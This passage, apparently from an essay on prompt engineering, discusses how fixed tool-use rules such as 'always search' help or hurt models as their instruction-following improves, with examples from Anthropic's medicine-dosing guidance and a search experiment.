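A new generation that follows instructions every time instead of half the time loses 18 points with the bad prompt and gains seven with the good one. A tester who used only one of these prompts would report that tool decisions had become worse or better, depending on the prompt.

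The formula also gives one reason why old rules stop helping. If a later model decides correctly on 92 of the 100 questions by itself, the narrower rule now lowers its score by two points. Anthropic describes something similar with its rule about code comments. The rule was wrong for some requests, but the company accepted that because older models did worse without it. The rule became a hindrance once the models' own judgement improved.

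"Always search" can still be a sensible rule. In Wu and colleagues' search experiment, no model did better by choosing when to search than by always searching. If searches cost almost nothing, a developer may reasonably accept 60 needless ones to avoid missing any of the 40 needed ones. Applying the same rule to other tools can make results worse, since Gemini 3 Pro solved fewer easy maths problems when it had tools available.

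When the stakes are high, a developer may want the model to search even if it probably knows the answer. Anthropic offers developers a block of instructions for questions about children's over-the-counter medicines. If Claude has web search, it must find the product's label and take the dose from there instead of from memory. Without web search, it refers the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. Anthropic accepts that the searches take time and cost money, and it provides different wording for different models. The instructions apply to a narrow set of questions, which the model can usually recognize from the conversation, and they cover the case without web search, so a model that follows them more faithfully will nearly always do better.

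Most rules require some judgement. One sample condition in *The End of Shouting* restricts web search to the formats for restaurants, books, films and television, "or when core facts are missing". A model that follows instructions better will apply the part about formats more reliably, but to apply the rest, it has to identify which facts are missing and judge whether it can supply them itself.
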